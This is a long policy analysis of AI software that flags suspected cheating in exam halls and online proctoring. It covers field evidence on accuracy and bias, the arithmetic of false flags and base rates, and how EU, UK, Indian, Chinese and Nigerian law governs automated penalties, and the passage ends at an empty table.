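In a hall, the same weakness could lead to fewer flags for darker-skinned candidates. A webcam program raises a flag when it cannot find a face, but a hall system that fails to detect a candidate may raise none. It would then monitor darker-skinned candidates less closely, which would be unfair to everyone else. Alternatively, it might misread their posture more often and flag them more. An authority can find out which happens by comparing flags and missed detections between groups in recordings from its own halls, under their usual lighting.

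### The Twente experiment

Field data seldom show how many cheats the software missed, because nobody knows who cheated. Bergmans and colleagues avoided this problem at the University of Twente in the Netherlands by choosing the cheats in advance. They paid 30 computer science students to sit a specially written test under Proctorio. Six were to cheat by methods of their own choosing, mainly technical ones. Five were to act nervously while working honestly, and the other 19 were to behave as usual.

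At the default settings, Proctorio gave none of the six cheats a high suspicion level. The two highest scores, 51 and 49, went to honest students, one of whom was acting nervously. The highest score for a cheat was 48. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles caught one of the six cheats and wrongly suspected one honest student.

The researchers then tried other settings, which they chose knowing who had cheated. When they gave sound more weight, at least one recording from each of three cheats reached the high level of 60, as did recordings of three honest students. No setting they tried brought the remaining three cheats even into the top fifth of scores.

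A sample this small cannot establish an error rate. Even if the software detected as many as 39% of such cheats, it would miss all six about one time in twenty. The absence of false positives at the default settings is equally weak evidence of safety, since software that wrongly flagged nearly 12% of honest students would also flag none of the 24 about one time in twenty. According to Motherboard, Proctorio's spokesperson objected that other studies had larger samples and covered more disciplines.

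The cheats were also technically skilled and used their own computers, which candidates in a supervised hall cannot do. Like these webcams, hall cameras record only what is in view, so a candidate who knows where the camera is can keep a note out of sight.

### ProctorU's decision and newer systems

In May 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU stopped selling supervision by AI alone. Its chief executive, McFarland (2021), wrote in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work* that institutions were reviewing only 11% of the sessions the company recorded, and that some of those reviews were wrong. He argued that software could detect somebody blowing their nose but could not tell whether they had an allergy or had hidden chemistry notes in the tissue.

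ProctorU sells human supervision, so it had a commercial interest in this argument. But McFarland was also criticising a service that the company had been selling, which makes the admission more credible. It is also consistent with an audit at the University of Iowa, which found, according to EFF, that only 14% of teaching staff there analysed the results they received from Proctorio. No published data supports McFarland's claim that live proctors reduce the incidents left for teachers by 85%.

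All this field evidence dates from 2020 and 2021. The software has improved since and is now much less likely to lose track of a face in poor light, but better detection does less to establish why a candidate turned round. Nobody appears to have published a count like California's for a newer system, including the Chinese ones, which operate on the largest scale. 央视新闻's *高考新增AI监考员* (2026), a report by the news service of China's state broadcaster, describes how the gaokao software extracts the footage before and after a suspicious moment for a reviewer to confirm. Examination authorities whose staff already check every clip could produce such a count with almost no extra work.

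### Disability, illness and nervous habits

EFF says candidates can be flagged for innocent behaviour such as closing their eyes to think or stimming, which is repetitive movement that is common among autistic people and often helps them stay calm. Some ExamSoft users with diabetes faced restrictions on food and insulin, and were more or less told that a flag was unavoidable. At Twente, the reviewers found that some students had received many flags for looking away because they were restless or working out an answer on paper.

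In an exam hall, a candidate with a tic may jerk towards a neighbour, and one with back pain may keep twisting round. A candidate with hay fever has to keep reaching into a pocket for tissues, and a glucose monitor may look like a forbidden device. The rate at which software flags such candidates is unknown. Yoder-Himes and colleagues left disability for later research because they had data on only a few disabled students.

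The evidence on nervousness is mixed. None of the five Twente students who acted nervously reached the high level at the default settings, but they were acting, and their marks had no consequences. Real anxiety about these systems is well documented. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 undergraduates who had used Proctorio and found that students feared being wrongly flagged. Xu and colleagues suggest adding heart-rate or breathing sensors to detect "cheating or anxiety-related behaviors". In an entrance examination this would probably lead to more false flags, because a racing heart is normal there and the readings would not show whether anxiety or cheating caused it.

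Authorities can reduce these errors without improving the software. Before the examination, candidates could declare a condition that affects how they move or what they need at the desk. The centre would keep a short note against the seat number, and anyone reviewing a flag from that seat would read it first. The supplier would not need any medical information. This does not help candidates who have no diagnosis or prefer not to disclose one, so reviewers should still consider an innocent explanation when there is no note.

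### More footage than people can watch

The strongest practical argument for flags is the volume of video. The 138,560 cameras that the NTA counted in June 2026 would record about 450,000 hours over one NEET sitting. Watching all of it once would take roughly 56,000 eight-hour working days. If software picked out 1%, reviewing that footage would take about 560 working days, which a large agency could manage within a few weeks. South China Morning Post's *Chinese provinces bring in AI to stop cheating in gaokao* gives the same reason for China's systems.

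Software also applies the same settings in every room and does not get tired. In China it flags invigilators' behaviour as well as candidates', which could help catch staff who take part in fraud. A saved clip can help an honest candidate dispute an accusation that might otherwise rest only on an invigilator's memory.

These benefits depend on whether the selected 1% contains more cheating than any other 1%. An authority can test this by mixing flagged clips with randomly chosen unflagged ones and giving them to reviewers who do not know which are which. If reviewers find violations at about the same rate in both, the software saves work only because most of the footage goes unwatched.

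### Evidence of deterrence

Flags might also deter people from cheating, even if the software is poor at catching them. Most of the Twente students believed Proctorio would deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compared Proctorio to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it.

Their survey of earlier research includes several comparisons of scores with and without supervision. Dendir and Maxwell followed two online courses from 2014 to 2019 and found that average scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points after webcam proctoring began. Alessio and colleagues studied 147 students and found that those without proctoring scored 14% higher and took twice as long. The obvious interpretation is that unsupervised students were looking things up.

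*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) notes that the drop Dendir and Maxwell measured may reflect stress from the proctoring and other differences between terms, as well as less cheating. Hylton and colleagues found a gap of only 3% and attributed it to anxiety. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, 30% of participants withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one, so supervision can also change who takes part.

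Vazquez and colleagues studied 974 economics students. In the classroom course, unsupervised students scored 11% to 15% higher than those with a proctor in the room. In the online course, the gap between unsupervised and web-proctored students was 5% on one examination and under 1% on another. The researchers attributed the larger classroom gap to students working together.

Together, these studies make it likely that supervision deters some cheating. However, they compare supervision with no supervision, whereas NEET and gaokao candidates already sit in front of invigilators and cameras. The added deterrent effect of behaviour-flagging software is unknown and may be small.

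Deterrence also wears off if nothing follows a flag. McFarland observed that students soon work out that their teacher has no time to watch the recordings. An authority can keep the threat credible by having people review some of the footage, then publishing what share they reviewed and how many violations they confirmed. The flag itself does not have to carry a penalty to deter candidates, as long as they expect somebody to look at the footage.

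An examination authority could measure the software's effect directly in a large examination by choosing at random which centres use it, telling candidates at those centres in advance, and keeping invigilators and ordinary cameras the same everywhere. It could then compare how often candidates at neighbouring desks share the same wrong answers at centres with and without the software. This trial would detect only copying, but its results would not depend on the software's own flags.

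## How likely is a flagged candidate to have cheated?

If software flags only 1% of honest candidates, a flagged candidate is not necessarily 99% likely to have cheated, because the 1% is a share of honest candidates, not of flagged ones. Lawyers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) uses likelihood ratios to show how forensic experts can avoid it.

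The share of flagged candidates who are in fact guilty is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on three numbers:

- **b**, the base rate: the share of all candidates who cheat.
- **s**, the catch rate: the share of cheats whom the system flags.
- **f**, the false positive rate: the share of honest candidates whom it flags.

PPV = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 candidates sit an examination and 1% of them cheat. That makes 1,000 cheats and 99,000 honest candidates. If the system flags 90% of the cheats and 1% of the honest candidates, it produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones. Of the 1,890 candidates flagged, 900 cheated, or about 48%.

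Now suppose only 0.1% cheat. The same system catches 90 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest candidates, so about 8% of those flagged are guilty. The number of false flags has hardly changed, because nearly everyone was already honest.

| | 1% cheat | 0.1% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 100,000 candidates | 900 | 90 |
| False flags per 100,000 candidates | 990 | 999 |
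| Positive predictive value | 48% | 8% |
| Correct flags among 2 million | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| False flags among 2 million | 19,800 | 19,980 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 1% false-flag rate is close to the estimate in *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) for software that detects copied typing in Duolingo's online English test. The rate for a camera in an exam hall could be much higher. The 90% catch rate is generous.

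With less accurate software, most flags can be wrong even when the behaviour is fairly common. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the formula to iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for border crossings, using a catch rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 24%. If 5% of travellers lied, only 14% of the people the system labelled as liars would be lying.

The share of flagged candidates who cheated can also differ between groups. If 1% of candidates in one group cheated and the system flagged 5% of the honest ones, perhaps because it tracked darker faces badly, only 15% of the flagged candidates in that group would be guilty.

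An authority can calculate an upper limit on the PPV without knowing its system's accuracy, because the PPV cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of candidates flagged. California's bar examination flagged 36% of its online candidates, so even if 5% had cheated and the system had caught them all, at most 14% of the flags could have been correct.

### How common cheating is

Nobody knows the true base rate of cheating because successful cheats leave no record, but proven cases give a minimum. In England, exam boards penalised 4,735 of 1,376,480 students (0.3%) in the main school examinations of summer 2025, according to *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). That figure covers a whole summer of papers and includes offences such as disruptive behaviour, so the rate of proven cheating in any one paper was lower.

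The recorded rate of cheating in JEE Main is lower still. The Free Press Journal reported that the NTA debarred 57 candidates after the April 2026 session and withheld the results of 56 others for further investigation. The Morung Express' *JEE Mains result* puts attendance at 1,034,330. Even if all 113 were guilty, the rate would be about one candidate in 9,000.

Invigilators probably miss most cheating. The exam security company Caveon sent undercover candidates to more than 100 professional examinations in the United States. Its *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) reports that they completed over 90% of their scripted cheating and theft tasks undetected, though an alarming result helps Caveon sell its services. If invigilators elsewhere also caught about one cheat in ten, the true rate of cheating would be around 3% for the English examinations and 0.1% for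 JEE Main. This crude adjustment gives only a rough idea of the range.

Cheating can be far more common under weak supervision. *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) analysed a science course at a leading American university. In a midterm, one teaching assistant watched a nearly full room, and the answers suggested that at least 10% of the 242 students had copied. For the final, the professor used four supervisors, two versions of the paper and random seating, and the signs of copying almost disappeared.

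Remote examinations also have high rates of confirmed breaches. ProctorU, which sells exam supervision, confirmed breaches in 0.48% of sessions in the 15 months before the pandemic and in 6.6% in 2021, according to eCampus News (2022). The schools decided whether a breach was misconduct.

For a closely supervised entrance examination, a base rate of cheating between 0.1% and 1% seems reasonable, though uncertain. A leaked paper could make the rate much higher, but room cameras would not detect the candidates who had seen it, so camera flags would be no more reliable.

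The base rate must also match the kind of fraud the flag is meant to detect. Suppose 200 of 2 million candidates were impostors and the gate check stopped 180 of them. At a false non-match rate of 1%, it would also stop about 20,000 genuine candidates, so fewer than 1% of the people stopped would be impostors.

### What a second piece of evidence adds

The formula is easier to extend when it uses odds:

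Odds of guilt after a flag = odds before it × (s ÷ f)

The fraction s ÷ f is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the system flags a cheat than an honest candidate. In the worked example it is 90% ÷ 1% = 90. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the flag raises them to 90 to 99, which gives the same 48% probability of guilt.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that an honest candidate with one flag is no more likely than other honest candidates to get the second. If the second check is as accurate as the first, it flags 810 of the 900 cheats already flagged, but only about 10 of the 990 honest candidates already flagged. Requiring both flags therefore raises the PPV from 48% to 99%, but lowers the share of cheats caught from 90% to 81%.

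Two alarms from the same video do not meet this condition. A stiff neck may cause an honest candidate to set off one alarm for looking around and another for looking back. Suppose the second alarm also flags 1% of honest candidates overall, but half of those who set off the first. Then 495 honest candidates get both flags, rather than 10.

| Evidence against the candidate | PPV if 1% cheat | PPV if 0.1% cheat |
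|---|---|---|
| One flag | 48% | 8% |
| Two flags with independent errors | 99% | 89% |
| Two flags that often share a cause | 62% | 14% |

A seating plan is better evidence because it is independent of the video and the answers. Levitt and Lin looked for pairs of students who shared more wrong answers than their overall marks would predict. Pairs who sat next to each other in the midterm were about 62 times as likely as an average pair to be among the most suspicious 0.1%. But these neighbours made up only 0.5% of all pairs, so they would account for about three in ten of the most suspicious pairs. An authority that relied on similar answers alone would have accused many students who were not sitting side by side.

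Friends who sit together may also have studied together, and so make the same mistakes. To test this, Levitt and Lin recorded where students chose to sit for the final, then moved them to random seats. Students who had chosen to sit together shared no more wrong answers than chance would predict. If the authority assigns the seats, as in that final, friendship cannot explain why neighbours' answers match.

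Statistical tests for copying often produce a p-value, the probability that two honest candidates would have answers at least as similar. Reading this p-value as the probability of innocence is another form of the prosecutor's fallacy. Linden and Lewis (2015), in *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests*, propose reporting the odds of cheating instead, which requires stating an assumption about the base rate of cheating.

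A British immigration scandal shows how several checks can share a source of error. After a television investigation in 2014, the American organisation ETS used voice recognition software and two human listeners to look for impersonators in TOEIC, an English test it ran in the UK. The Home Office then accused 33,725 students of cheating and deported more than 2,400, according to the APPG on TOEIC, a cross-party group of parliamentarians.

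The listeners could correct the software if it confused two voices. But all three judged the same recordings, so if somebody had filed a recording under the wrong name, they would have agreed on the wrong person. An immigration judge raised this problem in a case on the Tribunal Decisions website, and was also concerned that a false positive rate of perhaps 1% was too high. The Upper Tribunal, however, found no good reason in general to doubt the voice analysis, according to the Home Office's instructions to its caseworkers.

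Whether a 1% false-positive rate is too high depends on the proportion of candidates who cheat. If half the candidates at a corrupt test centre had used impersonators, a check as accurate as the one in the worked example would be correct for about 99% of the candidates it flagged. In an examination where 0.1% of candidates cheat, it would be correct for about 8%.

### Setting the threshold by its costs

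*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes the equal error rate, a common way to summarise a system's accuracy across thresholds. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest candidates wrongly flagged equals the share of cheats missed. This measure is useful for comparing products but a poor guide to setting a threshold. With an equal error rate of 5%, if 1% of candidates cheat, only 16% of those flagged at that threshold would have cheated.

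It is better to count people. Suppose 0.1% of 2 million candidates cheat, and a stricter setting catches 60% of them while flagging one honest candidate in 10,000:

| Setting | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Honest candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,800 | 200 | 19,980 |
| Strict | 1,200 | 800 | 200 |

The lenient setting catches 600 more cheats and flags nearly 20,000 more honest candidates. If every flag led to a penalty, the lenient setting would be worthwhile only if one undetected cheat did at least as much harm as 33 wrongful penalties.

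The same weighing gives the minimum probability of guilt needed for a penalty. Let W be the harm of punishing an innocent candidate and M the harm of letting a cheat go unpunished. A penalty does less expected harm than leniency only if the probability of guilt exceeds W ÷ (W + M). If the two harms are equal, the minimum is 50%, and a single flag does not reach it in either version of the worked example. If punishing an innocent candidate is ten times as harmful as letting a cheat go, the minimum is 91%.

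The harms look similar if we count only places. An undetected cheat who wins a place pushes out one honest candidate at the bottom of the list and moves others down a rank, sometimes into a college they wanted less. A wrongly punished candidate also loses one place, which goes to the next person in line. An undetected cheat may also become a badly prepared doctor, which adds to M.

But a wrongly punished candidate loses more than a place. Careers360 reports that the NTA can ban candidates for up to three years and that they may face criminal proceedings. A candidate who loses a place to a cheat can try again the next year, while a banned candidate cannot. An accusation of dishonesty may also count against the banned candidate in other applications. W is therefore probably several times M, though no calculation can settle the exact ratio.

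The minimum PPV can be much lower for a step that harms nobody. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, a PPV of 8% means about two hours of work for each cheat flagged. An authority might well accept that, so it can use a lenient threshold to choose clips for review and require much stronger evidence for a penalty.

### The accuracy needed for automatic decisions

A defender of automation can accept all this arithmetic and reply that it only rules out inaccurate systems. If 99% of flagged candidates were guilty, automatic penalties might be fairer than the judgement of tired and inconsistent people. Rearranging the formula gives the false positive rate that a system would need to reach a PPV of P:

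f = s × b × (1 − P) ÷ (P × (1 − b))

With P at 99% and a catch rate of 90%, the results are:

| Base rate | Highest acceptable false positive rate | Innocent people flagged among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,900 | 182 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 110,000 | 18 |

These rates are about 110 and 1,100 times lower than the 1% in the worked example. Software that infers cheating from movement is unlikely to achieve them, because honest candidates also turn their heads.

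Flags from identity searches have a better chance of being correct. Suppose a search for duplicates among 2 million candidates required both a face match and a fingerprint match. If each check had a false match rate of one in a million and their errors were independent, the search would produce about two false pairs, compared with about 2 million from face matching alone. If there were 100 real duplicates and the search found 81 of them, about 98% of the flagged pairs would be correct. But a correct match would show only that one person appeared in two records. That person might have applied twice by mistake, or a clerk might have attached the wrong photograph and fingerprint to an application.

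To support a supplier's claim that it meets the standard of a false positive rate below one in 110,000, with 95% confidence, the authority would have to test about 330,000 honest candidates without a false flag. It could not use a real sitting and assume that everyone was honest, because at a base rate of 0.1% a group that size would include about 330 cheats. The authority would have to separate their flags from the false ones.

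Checking flagged candidates directly takes fewer people. If investigators picked 299 flagged candidates at random and all proved guilty, the authority could be 95% confident that the PPV was at least 99%. But it is hard to establish whether each candidate cheated. A hidden phone may prove it, but a glance towards another desk does not. Investigators also cannot confirm an error rate of 1% if they are wrong in more than 1% of cases themselves.

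*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) tested its method against a testing programme's own list of cheats, but warned that the list might contain mistakes and recommended treating detections as initial screening. The share of cheats a system catches is also hard to check. Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors*, point out that when reviewers examine only flagged candidates, nobody can count the cheats the system missed.

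A verified figure can also go out of date. If 99% of flagged candidates have cheated when 1% of all candidates cheat, that share would fall to 91% if only 0.1% cheated, with no change to the software. Surveillance that deters cheating therefore makes its flags less reliable. New cheating methods or different cameras could also change the figure, so the authority would need to repeat the checks at every sitting.

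Authorities could start with the cases they already investigate. The NTA withheld the results of 110 candidates after the second session of JEE Main 2025. Careers360's *JEE Main 2025 withheld results declared* reports that the agency later released the results of those whose documents proved to be in order and sent the others notices asking for an explanation. The agency did not publish how many were in each group, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its suspicions were right.

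## What the law requires before a flag can harm a candidate

Hardly any law states how accurate a flag must be before an authority acts on it. Most of the relevant laws regulate who makes the decision. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Nigeria all restrict decisions made by software alone, while India relies mainly on an older duty to hear people before penalising them. It matters to candidates whether the law requires a person to examine the case before the harm occurs or only after a complaint, when someone else may already have their place.

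### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if a candidate does not invoke it.

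A cancelled result or a ban clearly affects a candidate significantly. Being refused entry to an examination held once a year most likely does too, and automatically withholding a result may, even if the authority calls the step provisional. Queuing a clip for review probably does not, as long as nothing happens to the candidate until somebody has watched it.

The prohibition has three exceptions, and an examination authority would struggle to use any of them:

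- **Contract.** The automated decision must be necessary for a contract with the candidate. A public examination may involve no contract, and an automatic penalty is hardly necessary if a person could decide.
- **Explicit consent.** Candidates cannot consent freely if refusing costs them the examination.
- **Authorisation by law.** EU or national law must permit the decision and protect the person's rights.

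If the decision relies on biometric identification, the authority also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In practice, a European authority that wanted to impose penalties automatically would need a statute.

The court held that a national law allowing automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. A legislature could perhaps let software cancel a result and have an official examine the case afterwards, but it could not make the software's decision final. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child, and many entrance candidates are children. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them as the articles do.

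### When a supplier's flag is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

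The court rejected this division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would owe them no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

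Suppose a proctoring company sends flags to an examination board, and an official confirms each one with a click. If a flag almost always leads to a penalty, a court could treat the flag as the decision, which would be unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff almost always followed the scores. That reading is plausible, but the judges did not examine how carefully bank staff looked at applications, and it remains uncertain how much review is enough.

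Careful reviewers may still agree with the software most of the time. If 99% of flagged candidates had cheated, a careful reviewer would confirm nearly every flag. A high rate of agreement is stronger evidence of carelessness when it exceeds the share of flagged candidates who cheated. In the earlier worked example, 48 of every 100 flagged candidates had cheated, so officials who upheld 95 of those flags would penalise at least 47 honest people. California's bar examiners sent notices in only about one in seven flagged cases. A European board with a similar rate could argue convincingly that its flags did not decide the outcome.

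Under joint guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An official who sees only a suspicion score and a still picture would probably not meet that standard if the full recording was available.

The ruling also affects whom the candidate can hold responsible. Boardman, a data protection lawyer, explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must comply with Article 22, as well as the lender. But SCHUFA runs its own scoring business, whereas an examination supplier usually handles data on the board's instructions. That makes the board the "controller", the body legally responsible for both the flag and the penalty, and the candidate would complain about the board. The supplier could be directly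 responsible if it used the data for its own purposes, such as building a list of suspected cheats to sell to several boards.

### The right to an explanation

In 2025, the same court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what people can ask to know about an automated decision that affects them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her too poorly. The information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. According to the judgment, published on BAILII, she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

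The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The judges suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. An examination board might tell a candidate that the software raised a flag because it measured a head turn of 50 degrees for four seconds, and that a turn of less than three seconds would not have triggered one. The candidate could then check the recording or explain the movement, whereas a notice saying only "Anomalous behaviour detected" would not tell them what they had to explain.

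A supplier may object that such details are trade secrets. The court held that the controller must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. A board therefore needs a contract that requires its supplier to disclose how the software reached a flag, at least to a regulator or judge.

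This right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions. A board that reviews flags properly therefore owes the candidate less explanation of the software under this provision than one that accepts flags without real review. The candidate can still request a copy of their personal data, which would normally include the footage and any score the software assigned them.

### Exam monitoring under the AI Act

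The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap because it regulates software that helps people make decisions. It classes some uses as high-risk, meaning legal but subject to additional duties. The list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" in the context of educational institutions. A national testing agency is not a school or university, but an examination that decides admission to one probably falls within that wording.

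The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, cover monitoring in exam halls and online, both live and from recordings. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, although national regulators are expected to follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

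The Commission's draft does not settle how to classify software that compares answer sheets after the examination. It says that a system must both monitor and detect to qualify, and it excludes plagiarism checks on homework because students write homework unsupervised. Answer comparison may detect copying without monitoring anybody, but candidates write those answers under supervision.

One exemption in the Commission's draft applies when a human proctor first notices something suspicious and then uses an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The draft treats the system as merely improving a completed human activity, so it is not high-risk. The same software would be high-risk if it flagged the candidate first. The exemption is questionable because a proctor who already suspects a candidate may be especially ready to believe a report that supports the suspicion. It also fits poorly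 with the Act's rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, since Italy's data protection authority classed Bocconi's proctoring flags as profiling.

#### Identity checks

The Act treats one-to-one verification more leniently, excluding systems that do only this from its biometric category. The Commission would also exempt identity checks during a test from the education category, as a narrow procedural task, because a human proctor decides whether the candidate may continue and whether to impose a penalty. That reasoning would not apply to a gate that automatically refused entry.

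A product can also lose the exemption when its supplier combines it with others. Under the draft, the Commission assesses connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A package that added failed face matches to a candidate's suspicion score would therefore probably be high-risk as a whole.

Software that searched for known impersonators by comparing faces on the hall's cameras with a database, without candidates' active involvement, would be remote biometric identification, which has its own high-risk category in the Act. For most such systems, the Act will forbid the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It has no equivalent rule for behaviour flags, which are probably much less reliable than face matches.

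#### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission counts posture, movement and heartbeat among the biometric data that such systems can use. A European school therefore could not adopt Xu and colleagues' suggestion to add heart-rate sensors that detect anxiety during examinations. Software that records only a turned head does not infer an emotion, but a product that labelled the same candidate "nervous" would probably be illegal, even if a person reviewed the label.

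#### Oversight and explanations

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the examination board, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The board must also tell candidates that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them.

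These duties do not create a right to have a person examine every case. Apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, a board could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act by supervising the system as a whole. The GDPR is still the main basis for requiring a human decision on an individual flag.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If a board uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms a candidate, the board must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even when a person made the final decision, so it covers the human-reviewed cases that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling leaves out.

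### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, including exam monitoring. Legislators cited delays with the technical standards and national authorities, according to the text on EUR-Lex. European boards therefore do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26, though the GDPR and the emotion ban already apply.

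It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies to exam monitoring. The consolidated timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists only three postponed sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them. Formally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes exam monitoring high-risk is in a postponed section, so an exam board could argue that its system is not yet high-risk. For now, a candidate who wants an explanation of an automated decision has a safer claim under the GDPR.

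Older products may stay exempt for longer. If a supplier puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. The supplier can still sell further copies of the same model after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which should cover most national examinations. A private university could keep using an unchanged product indefinitely without it having to comply. Most suppliers update their software often, but it is unclear which updates would count as a significant change.

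### The United Kingdom

On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework based on safeguards.

An organisation may now make many significant decisions by software alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This Act would therefore allow a British exam board to cancel a result automatically because of a behaviour flag, and to involve a person only if the candidate asked. The board's other legal duties, such as fair procedure, might still prevent this.

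The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify somebody. A board that turned candidates away solely because of a face mismatch would need either their explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. British law therefore protects candidates more strongly against an automatic face check than against an automatic judgement about how they moved. This makes sense as a rule about sensitive data, but the evidence on accuracy would support stronger protection against judgements about movement.

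Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes proper review as timely, meaningful, competent and more than a token gesture. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance.

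### India, China and Nigeria

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of Article 22. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use the data to make a decision affecting the person, and it provides for correcting data and handling complaints. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, these duties start only in May 2027. The government can also exempt public bodies it names. Even when the Act is fully in force, a candidate will be able to use it more easily to challenge a wrong photograph than to challenge an official's reliance on a flag.

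Indian candidates have better protection in administrative law. Under the principles of natural justice, a public authority must normally tell a person what it alleges and consider their reply before imposing a penalty. A candidate can ask a High Court to enforce this against the NTA. Although the principles do not mention software, an authority that cancelled a result because of a flag, without considering the candidate's reply, would struggle to show that it had given them a hearing. The principles offer less protection to candidates flagged at the gate, because a hearing before the examination starts is impractical.

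Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people the right to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and to refuse a decision made only by automated means. Unlike the European prohibition, this protection depends on the candidate using it, which is difficult for someone who does not know that software was involved.

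Under China's facial recognition measures, in force since June 2025, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It must also offer a reasonable alternative to people who refuse. Other state rules on identity checks override these measures, so an examination authority might be able to use one to require a face scan.

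The Chinese education ministry's rules on violations in national examinations require at least two invigilators or inspectors to sign the record of a violation found during the examination. Officials can also establish a violation by replaying the video. Before imposing a penalty, the authority must recheck the facts and evidence, give its reasons and let a candidate who disputes the facts respond. The candidate then has 15 days to ask a higher authority for a review. The rules date from 2004 and were amended in 2012, so they were not written for AI flags, but they require people to establish the facts.

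The rules' one weak point is that they treat candidates as having cheated if markers determine that the candidates' answers are identical. At least two officials must investigate, but an honest candidate whose neighbour copied from them could still find it hard to prove who copied.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 closely follows the GDPR. Section 37 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions again cover contracts, consent and authorisation by law, with a right to human intervention. A candidate could invoke section 37 against the Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board, which runs the university entrance test, or complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind Nigerian courts, so a board whose staff routinely approve flags could still argue that people made the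 decisions.

### Where a candidate can demand a human decision

Human review is fully meaningful when a competent person examines the underlying evidence before any adverse action and has the authority, time and information to reject the flag. None of these laws guarantees all of this in every case. The table shows how close each law comes.

| Law | Can the candidate demand a human decision? | When? | Against whom? |
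|---|---|---|---|
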